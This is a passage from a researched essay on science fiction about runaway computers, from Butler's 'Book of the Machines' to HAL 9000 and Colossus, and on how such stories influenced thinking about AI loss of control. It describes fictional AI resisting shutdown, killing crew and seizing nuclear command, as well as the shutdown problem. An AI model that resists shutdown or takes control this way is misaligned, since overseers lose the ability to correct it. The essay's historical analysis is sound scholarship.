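# Science fiction about runaway computers and its influence on thinking about AI loss of control since the 1960s

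## The stories and how their influence can be shown

In science fiction about runaway computers, a machine acts against or beyond its makers' orders and people cannot easily stop it. The best-known examples are films released between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills most of its crew, and *The Terminator* (1984), in which a defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war. Over the following decades, researchers and governments came to worry about a real version of this problem, which they call loss of control. Both critics and defenders of that worry bring up the films. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, people in AI policy often regard the whole category of risk as speculative and close to science fiction. How far the stories shaped the worry, and how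 far scientists gave storytellers their ideas, is a historical question, but much of what people say about it rests only on similarities between the stories and the worry.

### What counts as losing control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule an AI system whose actions matter to them. Official definitions agree on this but differ on whether control can be regained. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets a lower threshold, which is people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). In *Degrees,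 Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the two definitions and noted that the European wording does not imply that the loss is permanent.

The difference matters when the definitions are applied to a story. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), a machine in command of a starship fires on friendly vessels until the captain talks it into switching itself off. The crew has clearly lost control under the European wording, but under the Safety Report's wording the answer depends on whether the deaths of a ship's crew count as an extreme cost.

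Control can also be lost without a struggle, though most storytellers prefer the struggle because it gives them a plot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people passively ceding control and an AI system actively undermining it. Chin (2026) goes further in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. He ties control to setting and achieving goals, and concludes that people can lose some of it to systems far below superhuman intelligence, and have long been able to.

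A runaway computer goes against or beyond what its makers ordered and is hard to stop. It need not be malicious or conscious. The definition includes "beyond" because several of the machines below do exactly what people told them to do.

### What the 1960s inherited

The fear of losing control to machines predates the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand who had recently read Darwin, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under a pseudonym to argue that machines would succeed man as master of the earth. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints his call for "war to the death" against machines of every sort. Butler added that if people could no longer manage without machines, their servitude had already begun. This is the passive ceding of control that the Singapore document describes a century and a half later. Butler gave the argument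 three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In them, a philosopher reasons that machines are evolving far faster than living things and may become conscious, and his countrymen destroy their machinery as a precaution, before they have lost control of it.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. His robots are artificial workers made of flesh rather than metal, and they kill nearly every human. Čapek also explains why nobody prevents this. Universities petition for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse, and governments want more robots for their armies.

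In the early 1940s, Isaac Asimov wanted robots that would not rebel, so he gave them three ranked laws. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Because self-preservation ranks last, such a robot would normally have to let its owner switch it off. But the law against harm outranks the law of obedience, so a robot may disobey its owner to prevent harm. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows the danger of a similar arrangement. His robots are directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They stop people from doing anything risky, and use medicine to make them content with what is left.

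In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story about a page long, engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the resulting machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is now. One of the engineers leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut, securing the machine's power supply moments after it began operating.

By then the subject had reached people who built computers. Alan Turing discussed it in two 1951 talks that are easy to confuse. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May, he said that if a machine came to think better than people do, they would feel greatly humbled as a species, even if they kept it subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers,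 and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

Commentators disagree about how seriously Turing meant these remarks. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats the remark about turning off the power as a joke about people who feared machines. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the talks as satire with a serious purpose. On this reading, Turing was mocking intellectuals who dreaded losing their position, but he also believed that such machines were possible. The second reading seems to fit his words better, since in the same passage he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that it could cause anxiety. On either reading, he mentioned the power switch to say that it would not spare anyone's pride, not to propose it as a safety measure.

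### Wiener and the literal-minded machine

The most developed warning of the period came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people also concluded from this belief that they could always step in and change a machine's course. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it.

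According to Wiener, speed is enough for a machine of this kind to escape its maker's full control, even if it is no more intelligent than its maker. People may be able in principle to understand everything the machine does, but understand it only after the task is over.

He then applied the point to switching a machine off, which takes information as well as a switch. He compared operators who lack this information to a patient with ataxia, who cannot stand because his muscles, though healthy, give him no feedback about their position. If a machine works through its data faster than its operators can follow, they may learn too late that they should have turned it off. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may be bankrupt, with a warehouse of bottles nobody will buy, before he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

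Wiener drew on three fables. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy sets a broom to carrying water while his master is away, and nearly drowns because he does not know the charm that stops it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" a man with three wishes asks for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works brings him that sum as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. The father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses the last wish to send it away. The third tale, the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, fits less well because the genie, who has sworn to kill the man who frees him, is malicious rather than literal-minded. Wiener concluded from the tales that before people use any machine too fast to interrupt, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire and not just an imitation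 of it.

Wiener extended the argument to nuclear war, where he thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button. Nobody could train them on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably leave no one alive, so the machines would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener named Butler twice in the article, the second time in a passage on slavery, where he argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Unlike Butler's, the machine Wiener described has no will to power and would do its damage by carrying out its instructions.

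People in computing also read the fiction. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, Ascher (1962), a professor of mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, surveyed computer stories for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. She found that machines turning on their makers no longer seemed to be a major theme. She suggested this was because computers, unlike robots, usually cannot move about, and she cited another critic's view that Asimov's laws had made the obedient robot standard. More of the stories dealt with human responsibility, including the need for care when giving instructions that a computer will interpret literally. She thought fear of takeover might trouble the public more than the writers, and she quoted a local newspaper that had reassured its readers that "one can always pull out the plug".

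Her own concern was decision-making. She argued that a person might formally have the last word, but that the people who wrote the program and chose the questions had largely settled the matter by then.

### The runaway computers of 1954 to 1984

If Ascher was right about 1962, the lull was short. Within six years D. F. Jones, Harlan Ellison, Stanley Kubrick and the makers of *Star Trek* had all told stories about a computer that escaped human control, and in three of the four the computer had weapons.

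| Year | Work | What people built it to do | Why it turns | What happens when people try to stop it | Does it hold weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Fredric Brown, "Answer" | Combine the knowledge of every inhabited planet | Brown gives no reason; it calls itself God at once | Lightning kills the man at the switch and fuses it shut | No arsenal, only the lightning |
| 1966 | D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (film 1970) | Run the American nuclear deterrent and prevent war | It pursues peace by ruling its makers | It watches their plots and answers with killings | Yes, nuclear missiles |
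| 1966 | Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | Run the catapult that ships grain from the Moon, and later much else | It wakes as its hardware grows, and joins its technician's revolt | Nobody switches it off; its personality is lost near the end of the war | In effect: the catapult can bombard Earth |
| 1967 | Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Fight a world war, as three rival national machines | The machines become conscious, merge and hate humanity | One captive kills the other four to free them; the machine turns him into a shapeless blob | Yes; it has killed everyone else |
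| 1968 | Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Run a spacecraft | Uncertain; perhaps the strain of keeping a secret from the crew | It kills most of the crew before the last astronaut disconnects it | No, but it controls the ship |
| 1968 | *Star Trek*, "The Ultimate Computer" | Command a starship in place of its crew | It takes a war exercise for a real attack | It kills a crewman who tries to unplug it; the captain argues it into shutting down | Yes, the ship's guns |
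| 1973–81 | Stanisław Lem, *Golem XIV* | Plan strategy for the American military | It grows too intelligent to care about war | The military gives it up; it lectures to scientists and later falls silent | No; it declines the work |
| 1979 | James P. Hogan, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | Test whether people could still switch off a learning machine | Engineers give it a drive to survive, then attack it | It defends its power supply and fights until it recognises people as intelligent | Yes; it makes its own |
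| 1981 | Vernor Vinge, *True Names* | Protect government computer systems | Its makers cancel the project, and a leftover copy keeps growing | Two hackers fight it across the networks and destroy most of it | Only what it can reach through networks |
| 1983 | *WarGames* | Simulate nuclear war and run missile launches | It does not distinguish a game from a war | Cutting its power would set off the missiles; it stops after learning that nobody can win | Yes, nuclear missiles |
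| 1984 | *The Terminator* | Run American strategic defence | It judges all people to be a threat | War comes too fast for anyone to act; survivors fight it for years | Yes, nuclear missiles |
| 1984 | William Gibson, *Neuromancer* | Make decisions for a rich family's company | One of the family gave it a drive to merge with a second machine | It kills the police agents who come to arrest its human helper | No |

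Ellison's machine is the only one in the table that acts mainly out of hatred. The *Star Trek* computer mistakes a war game for a real war, while the one in *WarGames* treats real war as a game, and both mistakes are close to what Wiener feared from training machines on war games. *2001* is the only story in which someone disconnects the machine by hand. In the others, the switch kills anyone who goes near it, or using it would cause the disaster. These stories are early dramatic versions of what researchers now state formally as the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable machine that does not resist being switched off.

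Lem's story is unusual in that the generals lose control of Golem XIV completely and nobody is harmed, because the machine has no interest in anything they could be afraid of.

Six of the twelve machines in the table have weapons, or seven if Heinlein's catapult counts. This proportion doesn't represent science fiction in general, because the works were chosen for their runaway machines. Ascher looked at computer stories of every kind and found mostly satire, love letters and elections.

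### Kinds of evidence

A story has documented influence if testimony, a citation, an official record or a measurement shows that it had an effect. Without any of these, there is only a resemblance between the story and some later idea or event.

The best evidence of a story's influence is an official record from the time, such as a directive, minutes or a hearing transcript, in which somebody mentions the story while a decision is being made. Whoever wrote the record was not trying to help later film historians. A transcript in which a senator mentions a film shows that he had it in mind, but it may not show that he would have voted differently without it.

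People's own testimony can reveal their motives, which minutes of meetings seldom do. But they often give it decades later, and they may credit a famous film rather than a committee paper because it makes a better anecdote. Elon Musk has named Ellison's story as one that gives him nightmares, which is evidence that it made an impression on him, but not that it affected a decision. Second-hand testimony is weaker still. Turing's mother recalled that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his youth and that it "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

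A citation shows that an author knew a story, but not whether the story gave him his idea or he added it later to illustrate an idea he already had. The second seems likelier for Wiener, because his argument relies on checkers, feedback and reaction times, and would hold without the story of the broom. The evidence that a story influenced Turing is somewhat stronger. Gonçalves notes that Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence lists "The Book of the Machines" in its bibliography. This is the same book his mother recalled, though she qualified her recollection with "possibly".

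Shared personnel are weaker evidence of influence. Someone who worked on both a film and the science behind it could have carried ideas in either direction. The mathematician I. J. Good advised the makers of *2001*, but his paper on an "ultraintelligent machine" was published in 1965, before the film came out.

Surveys and experiments rank low here because most claims about these stories concern a particular scientist, president or law, and a shift in the average answers of several hundred volunteers is weak evidence about any of those. An experimenter who shows a film to half of a group can still establish cause and effect more firmly than any memoir can, and surveys and experiments would rank at the top for a claim about public opinion.

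Resemblance is the weakest evidence of influence, because similar works may share a source. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set long after the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade against thinking machines that left behind a commandment never to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind. The novel shares its alarm about machines with Turing's talks and Wiener's article, but all three may draw on Samuel Butler. Sci Phi Journal traces the crusade's name to him, and Pessimists Archive mentions a belief that his 1863 letter was the inspiration. Turing and Wiener both name Butler too, so his writings of the 1860s and 1870s could explain the resemblance even if Herbert, Turing and Wiener had never heard of one another.

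Similarities between scientists' ideas call for the same caution. The LessWrong forum post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* describes a "strong overlap" between the 1960 article and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. The overlap is real, and it is a good reason to look for footnotes and letters that would show influence. Without them, we can't tell whether the forum's members had read Wiener or had just grown up with the same story about the broom.

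## 2001: A Space Odyssey and the scientists who advised it

While making *2001*, Stanley Kubrick consulted I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both scientists expected machines to overtake human thought. Good is also important to this history apart from the film, because in 1965 he published an argument that many later writers on loss of control take as their starting point.

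### The intelligence explosion

Good had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, and the two had talked about intelligent machines. Most of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) deals with memory, meaning and artificial neural networks, which are machines made of simple units connected somewhat like brain cells. The argument that made the paper famous fills one paragraph:

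1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

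The third step follows almost directly from the first two. The fourth needs more support, because machines could keep improving without an explosion. If each generation's improvement were half the size of the previous one, the machines would get better forever, but their total gain would never reach twice the first improvement.

In the chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He wondered in a note whether a brain with too many neurons would become unmanageable, as some businesses and countries do. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and he supported this with guesses about cost. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a baby's for many times the money, and a baby Newton's for slightly more. They could then teach the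 machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that it might instead do harm on that scale.

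Writers who quote Good's famous paragraph often stop before the proviso about docility, as the documentary film-maker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat takes the proviso to mean that Good did not expect people to work out for themselves how to control such a machine. If so, the plan is incomplete, because a machine that truthfully explains how to restrain it is already cooperating, and Good does not say what people should do with an uncooperative one.

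Good had come closer to an answer in an earlier paper, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), based on a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. He predicted an "explosion" once a good enough machine went to work on designing a better one. He thought this might lead to Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". This is close to Norbert Wiener's warning about the purpose people put into a machine, and Good published it almost a year before Wiener's article in *Science*. The two men had been in touch, since Good's paper includes something Wiener had told him about models of neurons. But Good doesn't mention discussing the control of machines with Wiener, so this is only a resemblance.

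In the 1959 paper, Good also made a point about timing that he left out of the famous paragraph. He suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was nearly big enough to set off the explosion. If so, people would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

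### What Good took from science fiction

Immediately after the proviso, Good called it curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. It is unclear whether "this point" means the explosion or the need for control. If he meant control, he was exaggerating, since Turing and Wiener had both raised it. Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964), in the business magazine *Fortune*, also listed the fear that computers would push people into "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role".

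The three references Good attached to his sentence about the explosion are almost certainly his own earlier papers, not the science fiction he had in mind. His 1962 chapter cites a 1951 item in a statistics journal and the IBM paper for the same claim. The 1965 references are also numbered alphabetically, and these three fall between Gall and Hayek, where Good's name belongs.

Good described one story, without giving its title or author, in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. He thought engineers could get round this by letting the machine keep improving itself with new equipment until nobody would recognise it. He had made the same point in the 1962 chapter, where he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself but could be allowed to grow larger. That chapter mentions no story. He may have already read it and left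 it out, or he may have had the idea first and found the story later.

In both places Good treated the refusal as an obstacle to getting better machines. He did not mention that it was also a case of a machine disobeying its owners to survive, although his proviso was about docility.

Good's own account of why he wrote the paper does not involve fiction. According to Barrat, Good told an interviewer in 1996 that he wrote it after studying artificial neural networks. He had read the psychologist Donald Hebb on how brain cells learn, and IBM had asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early learning machine. Barrat dates IBM's request to 1960 and the idea of the intelligence explosion to about two years later. Both dates are too late, because Good had already discussed the Perceptron and predicted the explosion in a 1959 paper.

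The evidence shows that Good read science fiction and thought its writers had noticed something scientists had neglected, but not that he got the idea of an intelligence explosion from a story.

In the 1962 chapter, Good wrote that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines might hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to join together, which would be "a possible route to world government". Four years later D. F. Jones used a similar merger in his novel *Colossus*, though the similarity alone does not show that he had read Good.

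### The search for a computer expert

In a September 1965 memo, Kubrick told Roger Caras, the vice-president of his production company, that they needed a computer expert. Cinephilia & Beyond took the title of *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert* from this memo. The memo shows that Kubrick was looking for technical advice early in the production, but not who shaped HAL.

Archivists at Virginia Tech, where Good taught from 1967, record that he was a consultant to Kubrick before he left England, and say that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good". They cite no letter or conversation to support this, and the university has some interest in crediting its own professor.

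Other accounts describe Minsky as the film's adviser. The essay collection *HAL's Legacy* (1997), in which scientists discuss the film's computer, includes an interview with him called "Scientist on the Set". Minsky remembered a more limited role in *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, which Christopher Sykes recorded for Web of Stories in January 2011. He said Kubrick first came to him to learn about computer graphics. Kubrick was touring laboratories to see whether computers could produce much of the film, but in the end he had artists draw the flickering screens by hand. Minsky and Kubrick also talked about artificial intelligence at the studio.

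Minsky recalled that Kubrick told him nothing exact about the story. As his main example of the advice he gave, he said Kubrick had asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky answered that they would probably have good voices but would not understand much of what they were saying. HAL does understand what it says in the film, contrary to Minsky's prediction. If Minsky remembered correctly after more than forty years, he could hardly have planned HAL's breakdown without knowing the details of the story.

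Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the screenplay and published in 1968, is better evidence because it credits Minsky and Good by name. In the novel, the two men discover in the 1980s how to make neural networks grow by themselves according to a learning program, so that an artificial brain can develop much as a human one does. The real Good had written in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural networks and that teaching it would resemble teaching a child. The scientists' influence on HAL's fictional origins is therefore documented, but no similar evidence connects either of them with the murders HAL commits.

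Kubrick also consulted IBM, whose logo appears briefly in the film. On 31 August 1966 he wrote to Caras again to ask whether IBM knew about HAL's murderous behaviour in the story. Each letter of "HAL" comes one place before the corresponding letter of "IBM" in the alphabet, and many people have taken this for a hidden joke. Kubrick and Clarke both later called it a coincidence, and in the novel the name stands for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer". Cinephilia & Beyond reproduces their denials and an account of the exchange with Caras. Kubrick's letter gives the denials some support, because naming the murderer after IBM would have been an odd risk for a director who worried about what the company knew.

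### Why HAL breaks down

In the film, HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery* on a voyage to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake. Later it predicts that a part the ship needs to communicate with Earth will fail. Bowman goes outside to fetch the part and finds nothing wrong with it. A twin computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made an error, but HAL blames human error.

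Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small spacecraft, out of HAL's hearing, to discuss disconnecting it. HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips through the window. It then kills Poole during a spacewalk, turns off the hibernating crew's life support, and refuses to open the doors when Bowman tries to return to the ship. Clarke, the more scientifically minded of the film's two writers, did not want the lip-reading scene. According to Garfinkel's *Happy Birthday, HAL* (1997), he thought a computer would never be able to read lips, but Kubrick insisted on the scene for the drama.

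No one in the film explains HAL's breakdown, but Kubrick leaves clues. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let Bowman endanger it. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded message reveals that HAL had known the secret purpose of the voyage all along, while the two men running the ship had not.

Clarke explains HAL's behaviour explicitly in the novel. Mission planners had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole, although its makers had designed it to handle information without distortion. The strain of this conflict makes HAL commit errors that it cannot recognise as its own. When it learns that the astronauts may disconnect it, HAL takes disconnection to be death, because it has never slept and does not know that one can wake up again. It decides to remove the people who threaten it and complete the mission alone.

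In the novel, the conflicting instructions account only for HAL's mistakes, although people often treat them as the whole explanation. HAL kills because people are about to switch it off. Better orders might have prevented the first error, but HAL would still have resisted disconnection.

HAL's motive for resisting disconnection is also different in the novel, where it is afraid. In the film it could act as it does without any interest in its own survival, because a disconnected computer cannot complete a mission. Researchers who now study the shutdown problem usually have in mind a motive like the one in the film, since it requires no assumption about what a machine feels. This resemblance does not show that the film influenced them, because anyone who thinks carefully about giving a machine a goal could reach the same conclusion without seeing it.

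In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) calls HAL "malign", which doesn't fit the film or the novel very well. In the novel, HAL kills without ill will. Later researchers who took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion also rejected malice as an explanation, but associated it with fiction. The Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted such an explosion to have good consequences, dismissed resentful robot rebellions as "the stuff of science fiction". It saw the danger in machines that would compete with people for scarce resources. HAL doesn't want the crew's resources, but it doesn't resent the crew either, so the most famous runaway computer in fiction is a poor example of what the institute dismissed.

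### Disconnecting HAL

Most of the stories in the table above skip the practical side of switching a machine off, but Bowman and Poole discuss it at some length. They would have to cut HAL's higher functions without disturbing the automatic systems that keep the ship running, and then arrange for a computer on Earth to take over. Bowman points out that, as far as he knows, nobody has ever disconnected a computer of this type. Poole replies that none has ever gone wrong before, and Bowman explains that he is not sure what HAL would think about being disconnected.

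By the time the astronauts consider disconnecting HAL, they can't safely find out what a shutdown would do. The mission depends on HAL for everything, and nobody has rehearsed a shutdown. Unlike the operators Wiener worried about, the astronauts know enough to consider disconnection in time, but HAL learns of their plan before they can act on it.

Bowman gets back into the ship through an emergency airlock, without his helmet. He goes to the room that holds HAL's memory and removes its higher functions one module at a time. HAL tries to reassure him, asks him to stop, and says that it is afraid and can feel its mind going. Near the end it sings "Daisy Bell", a song its instructor taught it. This detail came from a demonstration Clarke had heard on a visit to Bell Laboratories, where researchers had programmed an IBM computer to sing the song in 1961.

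Bowman succeeds in disconnecting HAL, but only because he survives a few seconds in a vacuum and gets back into the ship through an entrance that HAL does not block. By then, four of his crewmates are dead. HAL's pleading makes the shutdown feel like a killing, even though the audience has good reason to want it.

It is hard to establish what audiences learned from this. One small piece of evidence comes from much later, when Garfinkel retold the plot for readers of *Wired* with HAL as the victim, defending itself against the crew's "treachery" and wisely refusing to let Bowman in. The joke depends on readers already knowing the scene and being able to imagine it from HAL's side.

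### Clarke's essay for *Playboy*

Eight months after the film's premiere, Clarke set out his views about thinking machines in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). He relied on the same two scientists. He took a passage from Minsky arguing that machines would not become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Minsky had added that people might or might not be able to keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke found that phrase ominous and complained that hardly anyone who studied the social effects of computers had faced up to it.

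Clarke then paraphrased Good's argument that once machines passed human intelligence, they would rapidly improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction", with new generations arriving every few months. He quoted Good's remark that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, but that people had played with fire before, to keep the other animals at bay. He replied that this time people might be the other animals.

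Clarke also quoted Good's line about the last invention but left out the proviso, so readers of *Playboy* learned about the intelligence explosion without the condition. Good's paper contains a second version of the line, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. It says that an ultraintelligent machine will more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century and be "the last invention that man need make". This version has no proviso and matches Clarke's wording, so Good may be partly responsible for the omission.

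Clarke was not much alarmed. He expected the machines to make most human work unnecessary, and thought the human population might eventually fall to a million or so. He expected the machines to have a separate culture in the background, under the sea or in orbit. He thought the two societies could live side by side for centuries, and compared the human one to the Amish, who prosper within a country whose technology they reject. In the end, he thought, the machines might leave for other parts of the galaxy.

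Clarke's other possible ending was Fredric Brown's "Answer", which he called "an echo from the future". He apparently retold it from memory, since he made mistakes. He dated the story to almost twenty years earlier, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* gives 1954. He also changed the order of events, so that the machine secures its power supply before it answers the question rather than after. This makes his machine more careful than Brown's or HAL, which leaves Bowman a way back into the ship.

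Clarke's Playboy essay is the clearest record of ideas moving both ways between science and fiction. He had used Good and Minsky to give HAL a scientific origin, and in the essay he presented their real arguments to a mass readership. He ended it with a short story, as though it belonged with those arguments.

### HAL as a goal for engineers

Many computer scientists remembered HAL more as a list of things a computer should be able to do than as a danger. HAL becomes operational in 1992 in the film and on 12 January 1997 in Clarke's novel. The later date prompted both *HAL's Legacy*, edited by the computer scientist David Stork, and Garfinkel's article in *Wired*. Garfinkel asked researchers how close they had come to matching each of HAL's abilities.

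Of HAL's abilities, speech recognition was the closest to being achieved. Commercial programs could recognise more than 60,000 words, but only if the speaker paused between them. Garfinkel expected engineers to match HAL by 2001. Vision was further off. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University said he could probably write a program to notice that Bowman had gone outside without a particular helmet. Recognising helmets in general was much harder.

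Understanding was the main difficulty. Doug Lenat, whose company was building a database of common sense called Cyc, said that understanding was almost all that separated HAL from an ordinary personal computer. After more than thirteen years of work, Cyc held over two million assertions, such as that dead people stay dead. Lenat had once thought Cyc would need only ten years to start learning English on its own, but he now hoped it would do so in 2001.

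Garfinkel treats even the murders as evidence of HAL's abilities. He writes that HAL would need common-sense facts like Lenat's to work out how to kill the crew. He also doubts that anybody had programmed HAL with a recipe for doing it, so HAL must have been able to make its own plans. *HAL's Legacy* includes an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett on who is to blame when HAL kills, but most of its chapters are about capabilities.

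Garfinkel's article shows that by 1997 researchers in quite different fields could use HAL as a common reference point while saying very little about control. It doesn't prove that HAL set the direction of anyone's research. Garfinkel chose HAL as the standard, and the researchers answered his questions. He reports that Lenat started Cyc to get away from abstract mathematics, and doesn't mention the film as a reason.

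### Good changes his mind

Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In it he said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the biography out at the ceremony, but Barrat obtained a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, after Good died.

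Good gave a political reason, which reversed his 1962 view that rival American and Russian machines would probably settle the matter by joining together. He does not mention HAL, Kubrick or any story in the passage that Barrat quotes. The only novelist in Barrat's account is Ian Fleming, whose James Bond inspired Good's car number plate, 007 IJG.

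## Colossus and the computer that holds the nuclear weapons

The international competition that Good blamed in 1998 drives the plot of *Colossus* (1966), a novel by D. F. Jones, who had served as a Royal Navy officer in the Second World War. In the novel, the American government gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles, and the computer uses them to take over the world. Universal Pictures released a film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in 1970. The story resembles what researchers now write about loss of control in many ways, but there is very little evidence that they took ideas from it.

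### The doomsday machine

Stanley Kubrick had filmed a simpler version of the idea before he made *2001*. In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American general goes mad and sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then tells the American president about the doomsday machine, a set of buried bombs connected to computers. If anyone attacks the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, or tries to disarm the machine, the computers will set off the bombs and make the surface of the earth uninhabitable. The president's adviser, Dr. Strangelove, explains that the machine can deter an enemy because no human can stop it, but only if the enemy knows it exists. The Soviet leader had planned to announce it the following Monday. The machine goes off when one American bomber reaches a target.

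The doomsday machine has no mind and would hardly count as AI. It follows a fixed rule, and its makers lose control because they deliberately left themselves no way to override it. Kubrick took the device from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation. Kahn described it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and rejected it as a deterrent, partly because nobody could control it.

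### Why Colossus has no off switch

Jones's computer can think, but the government builds it for much the same reason. A machine feels neither anger nor fear, so it will not start a war in a panic or hesitate to answer an attack. In the novel, the president is glad to be rid of the responsibility. Charles Forbin, the scientist who designed Colossus, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the president dismisses them. *Colossus*, an essay on a University of Southern California website, says such doubts are "strangely absent" from the film and that the premise is too implausible for the film to work as a warning.

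The builders put Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains, give it its own nuclear reactor and surround it with lethal radiation, so nobody can get in to switch it off once Forbin has switched it on. In *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, Sci-fi Interfaces' review of the film's technology, this is the one part of the story the reviewer cannot believe, and he asks who could have thought it was a good idea.

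David Pynadath, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, suggested why Colossus, unlike HAL, could not be shut down in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a humorous essay that gives career advice to evil machines. He pointed out that HAL came from a space programme and had a mechanism that let an astronaut shut down its higher functions. Colossus came from a military programme, whose designers feared other people more than their own technology. They sealed the machine to keep the Soviets out, which also prevented the designers themselves from getting in.

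Pynadath's explanation makes the decision easier to believe. If an American president could switch Colossus off, a spy might be able to as well, and an enemy might hope to frighten the president into doing it. But the designers could have built a switch that only worked when several officials used it together, which a single spy would have found much harder to misuse.

### How Colossus takes over

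In the film, Colossus monitors communications worldwide through more than 100,000 sensors and other devices. Soon after Forbin turns it on, it announces that there is another system. The Soviet Union has secretly built a computer called Guardian to control its own missiles. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and both governments agree. The American president hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do.

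The two computers start with multiplication tables and reach calculus in less than an hour. They soon exchange physics that is new to their makers, in a language no human can follow. The governments fear for their military secrets and cut the link. The computers demand that it be restored, and when the governments refuse, each computer fires a missile at the other's country.

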